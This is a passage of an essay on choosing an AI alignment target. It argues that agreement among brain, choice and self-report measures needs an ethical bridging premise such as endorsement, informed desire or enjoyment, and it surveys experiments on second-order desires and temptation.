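# From Converging Measurements of Value to an Alignment Target: Endorsement, Informed Desire and Enjoyment as Bridging Premises

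## What agreement between measurements shows, and the premise it leaves out

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or what is good for them. This includes choosing what a system should promote and solving the technical problem of getting the system to promote it reliably. An alignment target is whatever developers build or train an AI system to promote for a person.

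The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several possible targets for alignment: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts the same list. These targets can differ, since a person can ask for one thing, habitually choose another, and be better off with neither. Google DeepMind (2020), summarising Gabriel's paper, concluded that technical work alone cannot settle which values to select.

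Suppose a brain scan, a record of choices and a person's own words all agree on what that person values most. This agreement is evidence about the person, but it doesn't show that an AI system serving them should promote what they value. That conclusion may seem natural, yet it also depends on an ethical claim that people rarely write down.

### Three channels and what their agreement shows

A channel is one kind of evidence about what a person values. A typical measure for the neural channel is the response of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain, recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow and oxygenation. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, reviews experiments in which this region's response tracks the value of goods regardless of their category, which suggested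 to researchers that the brain has something like a common currency. For the behavioural channel, economists often use willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up to get a thing. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, describe cost-benefit analysis as taking this amount to indicate preference. The simplest measure for self-report is a person's rating, from 0 to 100, of how much they want something.

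Here is an invented example. One person considers three activities, and a researcher rescales each measure to run from 0 to 100.

| Activity | Neural | Behavioural | Self-reported wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video feed | 82 | 85 | 78 |
| Calling a friend | 55 | 50 | 58 |
| Practising the piano | 30 | 25 | 33 |

The channels differ by at most 8 points on any one activity, while neighbouring activities are at least 20 points apart on every channel. The channels therefore converge on what the person values and how strongly.

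Convergence matters because the methods go wrong in different ways. Head movement spoils a scan, a tight budget lowers what someone will pay, and a wish to look respectable biases a rating. These errors are largely unrelated, so they are unlikely to make all three methods rank the same activity first. If each method ranked three activities at random, all three would produce the same order only once in 36 tries, and with five activities only once in 14,400. Agreement would be expected if a single state in the person, the shared cause, drove the brain response, the choice and the answer. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) built this reasoning into the standard account of how to validate a psychological test. It reserves "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible, and calls agreement between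 near-identical methods "reliability".

The same paper describes several cases where measurements agreed because they shared an instrument. In a 1937 experiment, researchers measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals using an activity wheel. The two drives correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Yet hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box, supposedly the same drive, correlated at only 0.48. Much of what the wheel measured was evidently specific to the wheel. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for discriminant evidence as well, meaning that a measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits, including those that use the same method. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep these requirements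 and turn them into formal statistical tests on correlations corrected for measurement error.

In the example, familiarity is the obvious rival explanation to desire. Someone who opens the feed forty times a day knows it well, and that familiarity might raise the brain response, the choices and the rating together. The three measurements would then share a cause, but it wouldn't be desire. A careful study would also measure how familiar each activity is and check that the three measurements track wanting more closely than familiarity. From here on, we will assume that the researcher has done this and that the shared cause is a strong desire to watch the feed.

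### Why researchers would use the result as a target

Much of current practice already uses measured preferences directly as the alignment target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) to the ratings, then train the model to produce outputs that score highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that RLHF and several related methods assume that such a function captures human preferences well and that optimizing it yields aligned behaviour. If so, measuring preferences more accurately gives a more accurate target, and brain data look like a way to do that.

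Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose inferring the reward functions of the brain itself from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings. One of their routes goes through dopamine neurons, whose firing tracks the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In the simplest textbook model that gap is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

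where r is the reward, V the reward expected from a state onward, and γ a discount on the future. Someone who recorded δ and had a good estimate of V could solve for r. Another route is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from observed choices to a reward function that would explain them. The group suggests combining it with brain data, because choices alone fit many different reward functions.

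They acknowledge that this is hard. Human rewards have many components, fade as a person gets enough of something, and change over a lifetime. Comparing artificial networks with brains has not identified the brain's objectives. In one study they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well. A good match to neural data can leave the cause of the match unclear, even before any ethical question comes up.

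The ethical question does come up, in one sentence. Having inferred human reward functions, Mineault and colleagues write, "we could potentially screen them", implementing the relevant ones in AI systems and discarding aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. I think most readers will nod at that list. But

 aggression may be as much a part of human motivation as affection, and no recording marks one of them as fit to keep. Whoever does the screening brings the standard along. The group does say that alignment need not mean copying human loss functions exactly, and that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones. What they leave unstated is the test a drive has to pass. (Their proposal also concerns what a system is itself rewarded for, which is a slightly different matter from what it promotes for a particular person. The gap is the same in both.)

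Donoso's proposal, from January 2026, is to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, on human brain data directly. The motive is that ratings capture only part of how people value things. Brain activity produces the rating, so a recording of that activity might hold information that the rating drops. For alignment, Donoso suggests adding a neural term to the usual RLHF objective:

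J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model fitted to people's ratings. The last term keeps the trained model π_θ close to a reference model π_ref. The new part, B, is a number derived from activity in valuation regions such as the ventral striatum, the vmPFC or the orbitofrontal cortex. Researchers could measure B, or predict it for answers that nobody has read in a scanner.

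With the new term αB included, the model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp((r + αB)/β). If two answers have equal ratings and equal starting probability, but one scores a unit higher on B, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 when α equals β. Setting α above zero is therefore a judgment that, other things equal, an answer that excites the valuation regions more is a better answer. The neuroscience gives a reason to think B measures valuation, but it doesn't determine the size or sign of α.

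Donoso also mentions a more modest option, using neural signs of confidence to weight each rating by its reliability. This treats brain activity as evidence about the ratings and does not change the alignment target.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a small working system in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while ten people each judged 130 computer-generated images as satisfying or unsatisfying. Their best decoder recovered the judgment from the EEG about 81% of the time. When the decoder estimates the probability of satisfaction at below one half, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator runs again. The system is intended for people with impaired speech or movement, who could benefit greatly from such a signal. Work on robots has used a related signal. *Reinforcement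 Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes brain responses that occur automatically when a person perceives an error, and their appeal as a substitute for reward.

### The argument written out

Put in full, the inference from convergence to a target looks like this:

1. A state C in the person explains the agreement between the channels.
2. Whatever has property P ought to be the alignment target.
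3. C has property P.

So C ought to be the alignment target.

Line 2, the bridging premise, is a normative claim. Line 3, the factual premise, is an empirical claim about the shared cause. Together they entail the conclusion, and line 1 only identifies the state C. The evidence from convergence supports only line 1. A bigger sample or a better scanner makes it more certain that C exists, and may reveal more about its nature, but it doesn't change how well the bridging premise is supported.

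"C ought to be the target" is shorthand for saying that a system should promote the things C draws the person toward, such as time with the feed. Promoting the state itself would be a different and stranger project, because a system might do that by stimulating the brain and leaving the rest of the person's life alone. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin raises this worry about using human reward functions as a target. If the reward signal arises inside the head, direct stimulation could produce a life that scores very well.

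Butlin is also unusual in stating a criterion explicitly: a set of a person's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for that person. Human reward functions meet this criterion reasonably well at first. A high-reward life would plausibly contain food, good relationships and little physical suffering, and if progress in learning is itself rewarding, it would also contain knowledge and skill. But people seem to have several learning systems, which may not share one reward function, and the relation between reward and pleasure remains uncertain. Either way, the assessment depends on a view of what makes a life good, which Butlin takes from philosophy.

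### What could fill the gap

The baseline premise fills in P in the simplest way, by letting any actual desire count. If C is a desire, the factual premise is then automatically true and no further evidence is needed, which is why the gap is so easy to miss. Under the other candidates for P, C must meet further conditions.

| Bridging premise | Property P | What the factual premise then claims about the feed |
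|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The person actually has the desire | The person wants to watch it |
| Endorsement | The person, after thinking it over, approves of being moved by the desire | On reflection, the person approves of being drawn to it |
| Informed desire | The person would have the desire under specified better conditions, such as full and vivid information | Knowing what the hours lead to and what they displace, the person would still want it |
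| Enjoyment | The desire is for something that gives the person pleasure while they have it | The person finds watching it pleasant |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the dominance of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, so economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people's choices could reveal. Desire theories also have a moral appeal, because nobody has to judge anybody else's wants.

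Its problem is that some wants are plainly bad for the person who has them. In the encyclopedia's example, an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. He would be better off putting it down. Nothing suggests that more channels would help, because his brain, behaviour and words might agree perfectly at that moment. Hausman and McPherson argue that people often prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and that false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them.

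Each of the other premises corrects the baseline in a different way. Endorsement lets people judge their own desires. It resembles what the encyclopedia calls the global version of desire theory, which gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Informed desire corrects for ignorance. The encyclopedia's version considers what a person would want if fully informed about all the non-evaluative facts. It leaves out evaluative facts because a person who had also been told what is good for them would just be repeating the answer. Enjoyment comes from hedonism, the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It is a separate candidate because wanting, the pull toward a thing, can differ from liking, the pleasure of having it.

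Even for a single person, something can have one of these properties without another. Someone may know everything relevant about the feed and still want it, but disapprove of wanting it. Someone else may keep approving of piano practice while getting no pleasure from it.

Other views, called objective list theories, hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whatever their attitudes. On these views, the shared cause has much less authority. A strong desire for the feed would show what the person is like, but not whether the feed belongs on the list.

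### Part of a person's good, or a sign of it

A bridging premise can be read as constitutive or evidential. On the constitutive reading, a person's good consists of P. If P is informed desire, for example, being better off is just getting what you would want if you were informed. On the evidential reading, P is only evidence that something is good for the person, and the good itself consists of something else, perhaps something nobody has yet defined.

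Philosophers of economics disagree about whether satisfying preferences constitutes well-being or is only evidence of it. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that satisfying informed preferences constitutes well-being. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, rejects that view and holds that satisfying preferences can be evidence of well-being whichever theory of well-being is true. According to Hersch's summary in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hausman considers choices good evidence when people have true beliefs about the available alternatives, can competently judge what is good for them, and are aiming at their own good.

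Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink laced with arsenic. A person who knows about the poison, understands that death would be bad for her and is looking after herself will not drink it. Now suppose she believes it is lemonade. Her valuation regions respond to it, she would pay for it, and she says she wants it. All three measurements agree because they depend on the same false belief, and the drink kills her. The conditions can also fail without a false belief. A smoker may know that quitting would be better and keep smoking out of weakness of will, and a mildly hungry person may give a sandwich to a starving stranger. Giving away the sandwich shows what the giver values, but very little about what is good for the giver.

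The evidential reading also faces a difficulty, because treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people requires some prior notion of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch replies that similar platitudes would justify life-satisfaction surveys and many other measures equally well, so the account gives no reason to favour preferences when the measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds the evidential strategy incomplete as a defence of welfare economics. Hersch's objection seems right for hard cases, where a designer most needs guidance.

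The choice of reading changes what a designer should do. If endorsement constitutes a person's good, a designer who builds a system to promote what the person endorses has the right goal and can be mistaken only about what the person endorses. If endorsement is a sign of that good, the designer should expect exceptions and look for other signs too. Someone could also combine the readings, holding that enjoyment is what makes a life go well and treating endorsement as a fairly good guide to what a person will enjoy.

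### When a further measurement helps

Every premise except the baseline requires checking whether C has P, which takes a new measurement. That measurement must be able to give a different result from the channels already in use.

A high score from a new instrument is evidence that a desire has P only if that score is more likely when the desire has P than when it lacks P. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the person's desire for the feed has P, and a new instrument gives the feed a high score. If the instrument would do so 90% of the time whether or not the desire has P, the probability stays at 50%. If it would do so 90% of the time when the desire has P but only 30% of the time when it lacks P, the probability rises to 75%. An instrument that simply follows the existing channels is equally likely to give a high score in either case, so its score doesn't change the probability.

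The EEG decoder is an impressive new measure, but it fails this test. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the users' own ratings and dropped the trials in which a user's two ratings of an image conflicted. This was sensible for recovering ratings from brain activity, but a decoder trained to match self-report cannot independently confirm it. Campbell and Fiske observed that independence between methods is a matter of degree, and this decoder has little independence from self-report.

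An instrument must be able to disagree with the others, but that is not enough, because a random number generator can do that too. A useful instrument has to give a low score because P is absent, so someone must check it against cases where the answer is known on other grounds. For the feed, one more reading of how strongly the person is drawn to it would very likely be near 80 and settle nothing. Asking whether the person approves of being drawn to it is more promising, because that score could be low while the other three stay the same.

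## Testing whether people endorse what they want

Two people could produce the same three scores for the video feed and feel quite differently about it. One likes unwinding that way, while the other deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday. The endorsement premise treats each person's considered opinion of their attraction to the feed as decisive.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

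The idea goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as watching the feed. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. One kind, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads you to act. An actor preparing to play Iago might want to feel envy, to learn what it is like, without wanting to act out of envy. That actor has a second-order desire for envy but no second-order volition.

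Someone who forms a second-order volition sides with one of their desires over another, which Frankfurt calls identification. The person who keeps deleting the app has identified with the desire to be rid of it, and when they reinstall it, they act on a desire they disown. Frankfurt's own example is an addict who hates the craving. He calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. It acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

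Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes something a person, so using endorsement as an alignment target needs its own argument. The argument is roughly that when a person's desires conflict, a system that serves them must favour some over others. Strength is a poor basis for choosing, since a well-timed notification can make a desire strong. Endorsement is the person's own judgement about which desires should prevail, so a system that follows it takes the person's side, and the developer doesn't have to decide which desires are respectable. The economist João Ferreira makes a similar argument about public policy in *Which choices merit deference?*, writing that respecting a person's sovereignty means respecting the choices the person wants respected, which may not be all the choices they make.

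A more modest argument is that people who stop to consider a desire can take into account its downsides, what else they care about and how they felt the last time they acted on it. Their approval therefore carries information that the desire alone does not.

### Why a desire about a desire should win

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised an objection that Frankfurt's account still faces. A second-order desire is itself a desire, and calling it "higher" means only that it is about another desire. That gives no reason why it should prevail over the other desire.

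Suppose someone grew up in a house where rest counted as laziness. She wants to watch the feed, but she also wants not to want it. After a year of therapy, she wants to be rid of that second desire, which she now thinks she got from her father. If the highest-order desire has authority, this third desire overrides the others until she forms a fourth. Anyone who thinks the hierarchy stops at some level has to explain why it stops there.

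Watson's own proposal does not rely on a hierarchy of desires. When people decide what to do, they mostly ask which action is worth doing, and seldom which desire they would like to have. Watson therefore separates what a person values from what merely motivates them. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face but see nothing good in doing it. The player wishes to be rid of that urge because of a judgment about the act, and any authority the wish has comes from that judgment.

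Frankfurt gave a partial answer in 1971. When a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, so no further question arises. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is confident that another check would give the same result can stop without being arbitrary, even though they could go on forever. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) adds that a wholehearted person is satisfied with their own attitude, and that being satisfied is just having no wish to change it. The absence of a wish is not another attitude, so it doesn't need endorsing in turn.

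These replies end the regress. A person with a settled attitude has no reason to move to the next level, and the woman in the example was unsettled at every level until therapy, which seems right. The replies are weaker at explaining why endorsement has authority. Checking a sum repeatedly is useful because the sum has a correct answer, whoever checks it. Endorsing the feed repeatedly would be useful in the same way only if there were a fact to get right, such as whether the feed is worth the hours spent on it, and that is Watson's view. Satisfaction can also come from fatigue or a strict upbringing, and a person may have no wish to change just because they have stopped thinking about it.

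So the claim that a person's good consists in what they wholeheartedly endorse still lacks a defence. The claim that endorsement is evidence of a person's good is easier to defend, because approval that survives everything the person knows and cares about is unlikely to be an accident. Frankfurt's replies also affect how to test endorsement. If it has to be settled before it counts, a researcher has to ask about it on more than one occasion.

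### Asking what people would want themselves to choose

The researcher first records a choice. For example, a person with a free evening could call a friend but opens the feed instead. The researcher then asks which of those two options the person would want themselves to choose, and the answer is their stated meta-choice.

That wording comes from Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*. They gave people short hypothetical dilemmas. In one, a job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, while an otherwise similar job pays $140,000 but has awkward hours and allows about six. Respondents said which they thought they would choose and then which they would want themselves to choose. The people who answered both questions were 497 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, who faced six dilemmas, and 432 Cornell students, who faced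 ten. Ferreira puts the data at 929 people and 7,302 pairs of answers. That would be the total if everyone had answered every question, but some patients left for their appointments before finishing, so the number of usable pairs was probably somewhat lower.

In 28% of cases, people said they expected to do one thing but would have wanted themselves to do the other.

Some of those differences must be mistakes. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being a mistake, the two would disagree 18% of the time even if nobody felt any conflict. One of the student dilemmas, a choice between a free apple and a free orange to eat on the spot, gives a rough idea of the real error rate. Benjamin and colleagues included it because choice and expected happiness ought to agree there. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, the two answers disagreed only 5% of the time, which implies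 an error rate of under 3% per answer. Harder dilemmas surely produce more mistakes, but mistakes probably still account for a minor part of the 28%.

The surveys mainly compared what people would choose with what they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. Among the 2,699 people surveyed, including a national telephone sample of 1,000, the two answers matched 83% of the time. The mismatches tended to go in one direction. In the dilemma about sleep, 23% of the students thought the extra sleep would make them happier but chose the money, while 1% did the reverse. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices even after accounting for expected happiness. When asked afterwards, only 7% of the students said that any such mismatch had been a mistake.

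In a robustness check that combined the two comparisons, the researchers replaced what people would choose with what they would want themselves to choose, and their main conclusions held. People want themselves to choose things for reasons other than their own expected happiness, so measuring endorsement is not just an indirect way of measuring enjoyment.

All of these choices were hypothetical, so the gap between real behaviour and meta-choice could be larger or smaller than 28%.

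The question also may not measure what it is meant to. Ferreira treats the stated meta-choice as an observable measure of second-order desires, but the question is about which option to take, not which desire should motivate the person to take it. Someone who answers "call the friend" may think the call is more worthwhile, which is valuing in Watson's sense. Often this makes no practical difference, but it does when a person approves of an action and disapproves of one motive for it. Suppose he wants to call his friend out of affection and would hate to do it out of guilt. A system that sends him reminders of how long it has been since he last called would bring about the choice he endorses through guilt, a motive he rejects. To detect that, a researcher also needs to ask him what he would want his reason for calling to be.

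### Asking again, later and in other words

Ferreira makes the meta-choice part of a rule for deciding which choices to trust, and illustrates it with a woman called Norah. On Monday she chooses a snack to eat in a week's time, and picks an apple over a Snickers bar. A week later she can choose again, this time to eat straight away, and she takes the Snickers. The case comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which between 62% and 82% of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one when it was time to eat, depending on how hungry they were.

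Economists have two familiar ways of handling Norah's case. Some rely only on choices that stay the same across contexts, which yields no answer here because hers changed. Others rely on choices made after deliberation, and they favour the apple because they assume that people think better away from the food and act impulsively near it.

Ferreira would ask Norah to look back on both choices. A past choice is confirmed at the time of evaluation if the person would, at that time, want herself to make the same choice again from the same options in the same circumstances. Suppose Norah says, some time after both choices, that she would want herself to take the Snickers in either situation. Then her choice of the Snickers is confirmed, her choice of the apple is not, and the Snickers counts as better for her by her own judgement. If she had preferred the apple on looking back, the rule would have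 favoured the apple.

This rule gives no special status to careful deliberation. Norah might compare two travel insurance policies for an hour, buy the standard one and soon wish she had bought the premium one, in which case her choice would not be confirmed. A student who drifts into watching television before an exam would have that choice confirmed if he were content with the habit.

Ferreira's rule is cautious because it confirms a preference only when the person has actually made the choice and approves of it. If a person always opens the feed and always wishes he wouldn't, he has never made the choice he would approve of, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. A government can tolerate this. Ferreira suggests leaving smoking legal and offering free consultations to smokers who want to stop. An AI system could similarly keep the feed available and put the friend's number beside it,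 but it would still have to decide which to show first.

The timing of the question matters too. In another of Ferreira's cases, Norah loved a Wednesday theatre matinee, but a week later, after a night out drinking, she says she wouldn't want to repeat it. Her answer is a good guide to what she wants that afternoon, but a bad one to what she will want the next Wednesday. For the feed, a researcher should therefore ask on different days and in different states, such as Sunday night after three hours of watching and Thursday lunchtime.

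It takes more than a few repetitions of a question to show that an attitude is settled. Someone with no view who chose between two answers at random would have a 1 in 8 chance of giving the same answer four times in a row, and a 1 in 128 chance of giving the same answer eight times in a row.

The wording should vary as well. Ferreira recommends framing the same issue in several ways, giving people relevant information, pointing out where their answers contradict each other, and asking them to swear a solemn oath to answer honestly, as some experimenters have done. These precautions are sensible, but they can't guarantee a single answer. If a person approves of the feed under one description and disapproves under an equally fair one, their attitude is unsettled, and averaging the answers would hide that.

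### Checking the answer against demand for commitment

A person may say "call the friend" because it sounds better. One way to check is to offer something they would accept only if they meant it, such as blocking the feed for the evening.

Economists have a model of why people might want one. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account (2001), the value of a set of options A is

V(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

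where u is how good an option is with no temptation around and v is how tempting it is. Suppose calling the friend has u = 10 and v = 0, and the feed has u = 4 and v = 5. With only the friend available, the evening is worth 10. With only the feed, it is worth 4. With both, the person calls the friend, because 10 beats 4 + 5, but pays a cost of 5 for resisting, so the evening is worth 5. This person would like the block even though they would never have given in. If the feed's v rises to 7, the person gives in, and having both options is worth 4, the same as having only the feed.

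Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested whether some people feel temptation but resist it. In sessions at New York University, 120 people each wrote down a strange event from their own lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for about 45 minutes. At five unannounced moments, they had to type in the number, for $2 each time. Those who read the story during the task gave up one of the five payments.

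Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free decision during the task. A lottery then gave half the participants the free decision regardless of their ranking, and gave the rest better odds of getting an arrangement they had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe people who had preferred no access but were now free to read the story.

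Forty-three people (36%) ranked no access first, the free decision second and certain access last, as someone would who expects to resist, but with effort. The number falls to 28 (23%) if we count only preferences that people would back with a few cents or a few minutes of extra work. Just 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who wants no access because they expect to give in. Of the 43, 27 faced the free decision, and one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other people who faced it.

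Without the ranking, 26 of those 27 people would have seemed uninterested in the story, because choices alone don't show whether someone felt no temptation or successfully resisted it. The effort of resisting may also have hurt performance. About 52% of those with no access got all five numbers right, compared with 32% of those with the free decision, though the difference was only marginally significant after adjusting for what participants had asked for.

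Demand for commitment is still an imperfect sign of disapproval. Someone who has no objection to being a curious person may want the story out of reach just so they can concentrate and earn another $2. Refusing a block doesn't show approval either, since 41 of the 120 ranked the free decision first. Demand also depends heavily on price. Toussaert cites an experiment in which 59% of people accepted a commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at 25 cents. The offer is most useful when combined with the meta-choice, as it is here for the feed.

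| Would want themselves to choose | Accepts a free block on the feed | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | No | Endorses watching |
| Friend | Yes | Does not endorse watching and would welcome help |
| Friend | No | Unclear: may trust their own resolve, like keeping options open, or be giving the respectable answer |
| Feed | Yes | Endorses some watching, but finds the pull a nuisance or the amount too great |

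### Reflection does not always favour restraint

Much writing on self-control assumes that people, on reflection, side with their long-term goals. If that were true, a designer could skip the questions above and treat any desire that conflicts with a long-term goal as one the person doesn't endorse.

Such conflicts are common. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) signalled 205 adults at random moments for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. People said that 47% of the desires conflicted with a personal goal. They tried to resist 42% of all desires, and acted on 17% of those they resisted. These percentages come from a summary in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2021), which adds that resistance failed most often for desires to use media and desires to work. People also resisted strongly conflicted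 desires more often when others were present, which suggests that some restraint depends on being observed.

A conflict between a desire and a goal doesn't show which of the two the person would endorse. In a similar study by Delaney and Lades (2017), 142 people reported 2,059 desires from the previous day, and did not try to resist 44% of those that conflicted with a goal. Some may have been too tired to try, while others may have decided that the goal could wait.

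Nudges are small changes in how choices are presented that steer people toward healthier or more prudent behaviour. In a well-known argument for them, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, ask how many people make a New Year's resolution to smoke more or eat more doughnuts. Grubiak and colleagues reply that nobody has checked how much people care about keeping their resolutions. They showed 240 UK residents 32 statements, half favouring self-control and half favouring spontaneity, and asked how well they recognised themselves in each. One statement was about often feeling regret after ordering dessert, and another was about ordering the healthy dish and wishing for something tastier.

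The average score over the 24 statements about everyday life was 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is an even balance and higher numbers favour self-control. Individuals varied widely. More leaned toward self-control than toward spontaneity, but a large minority leaned the other way. People agreed with general principles on both sides. They thought it important to make long-term plans and stick to them (4.90 out of 7), and agreed even more strongly that occasional treats, even unhealthy ones, were an important source of happiness (5.87 when scored for agreement).

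The researchers also tested whether what people had just been thinking about would change their answers. Half the participants first described a meal they had loved, and the other half described an effort for their health that they felt good about. The two groups' overall averages were 4.06 and 4.08. This similarity is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to measure endorsement, although remembering a meal is a much weaker influence than having one in front of you.

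An average near the midpoint depends on which statements the researchers wrote, since including as many for restraint as for spontaneity doesn't make the two sets equally easy to agree with. The sample was also unrepresentative, and the questions concerned health far more than media. The result is still enough to refute the general assumption that everyone favours restraint on reflection. If a sizeable minority favours spontaneity on calm reflection, a designer who makes that assumption will be wrong about many people.

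On the two statements relevant to the feed, people tended to agree that they ought to limit their screen time (an average of 5.03) but were almost exactly neutral on whether they often felt regret after hours on the phone or watching television (3.91). They seem to answer the "ought" statement by thinking of a rule and the "regret" statement by remembering how they felt. Researchers who used only the word "ought" would conclude that most people don't endorse their viewing, and might build a system that keeps reminding them to cut back.

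### Endorsement in the design of AI systems

Some alignment researchers already build reflection into how they collect preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from evidence that people facing an unfamiliar question often form a preference on the spot, so when asked for a quick rating they answer before they have one. Their system has a language model discuss the question with each user.

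In the larger of two studies, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a simulated agent that picks apples in a small grid of orchards, some belonging to other agents. A program first groups examples of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user explains what is or isn't respectful about it. A language model then lists features the user may be relying on and others they might have overlooked, and prompts the user to say whether these matter and why. Once the user's view has settled, they judge the example for which the program's uncertainty is highest, measured as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". The whole conversation then serves as instructions to a language model that scores new behaviour on that user's behalf.

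Participants then labelled 50 new scenarios. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car. Across both studies, the reflective version predicted people's labels 9–12% more accurately than a version without the dialogue.

That is a useful gain from a conversation with only one round of each stage. It is less clear how far it supports the endorsement premise, because participants reflected on how an agent should behave, not on whether they approved of their own desires. They also gave their labels after the dialogue, which may have uncovered a view they already held or given them a new one. In either case, a model that had read the dialogue would predict the labels better. The difference matters because if a system can produce the endorsement it is meant to detect, endorsement after the dialogue doesn't show what people thought before it. Labels collected before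 the dialogue, or several weeks after it, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies the premise to people's reliance on the model. It counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no interest in learning to write it, in which case the model can just supply it. But if they have said they want to become a better programmer, supplying finished code every time may be a disservice.

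This is a better test than satisfaction with the answer, which would be high in both cases. But it concerns what the person *would* endorse, and in most conversations nobody has asked them. The model has to infer from a few lines of text what they would conclude if they reflected, and people who send identical requests may differ on this. When someone keeps returning with the same kind of problem, the model could ask whether they would like to learn to solve it. Their answer would give the model a stated meta-choice to work from.

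## Estimating what people would want if they were better informed

A person can approve of a desire after reflection and still be wrong about the thing they want. Suppose a woman has thought about it and is content to spend her evenings on a social media feed because she believes it keeps her in touch with friends. She hasn't noticed that strangers and advertisers now post almost everything she sees, so her approval depends on a mistake. On the informed-desire premise, a system should promote what she would want if she were better informed. Applying this premise requires specifying how much better informed she would be and finding out what she would then want.

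### From a perfect forecast to an informed adviser

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* says that Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* may contain the first in-depth discussion of the view that well-being consists in getting what you want. Sidgwick suggested identifying a person's good with what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The emotional forecast is hard to make. Someone thinking of getting a puppy may know that it will wake her at five every morning and still have no idea how she will feel about that in the third week. Sidgwick did not ultimately adopt the view, but John Rawls later built on it.

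Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaced the forecast with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire, without anyone praising, threatening or preaching. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. The idea comes from the psychology of learning. For example, a man who has feared dogs since one bit him at the age of four should find the fear weakening if he keeps picturing how ordinary dogs behave. Brandt limited the facts to those that current science or publicly available evidence supports, and counted a fact as relevant if dwelling on it would change the desire.

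Sidgwick and Brandt both ask what people would want for themselves once informed. This test gives the wrong answer when becoming informed changes what people can appreciate. Heathwood borrows an example from James Griffin, who had no taste for caviar. Griffin might have wanted caviar if he had trained his palate, but serving it to him without that training would not have benefited him.

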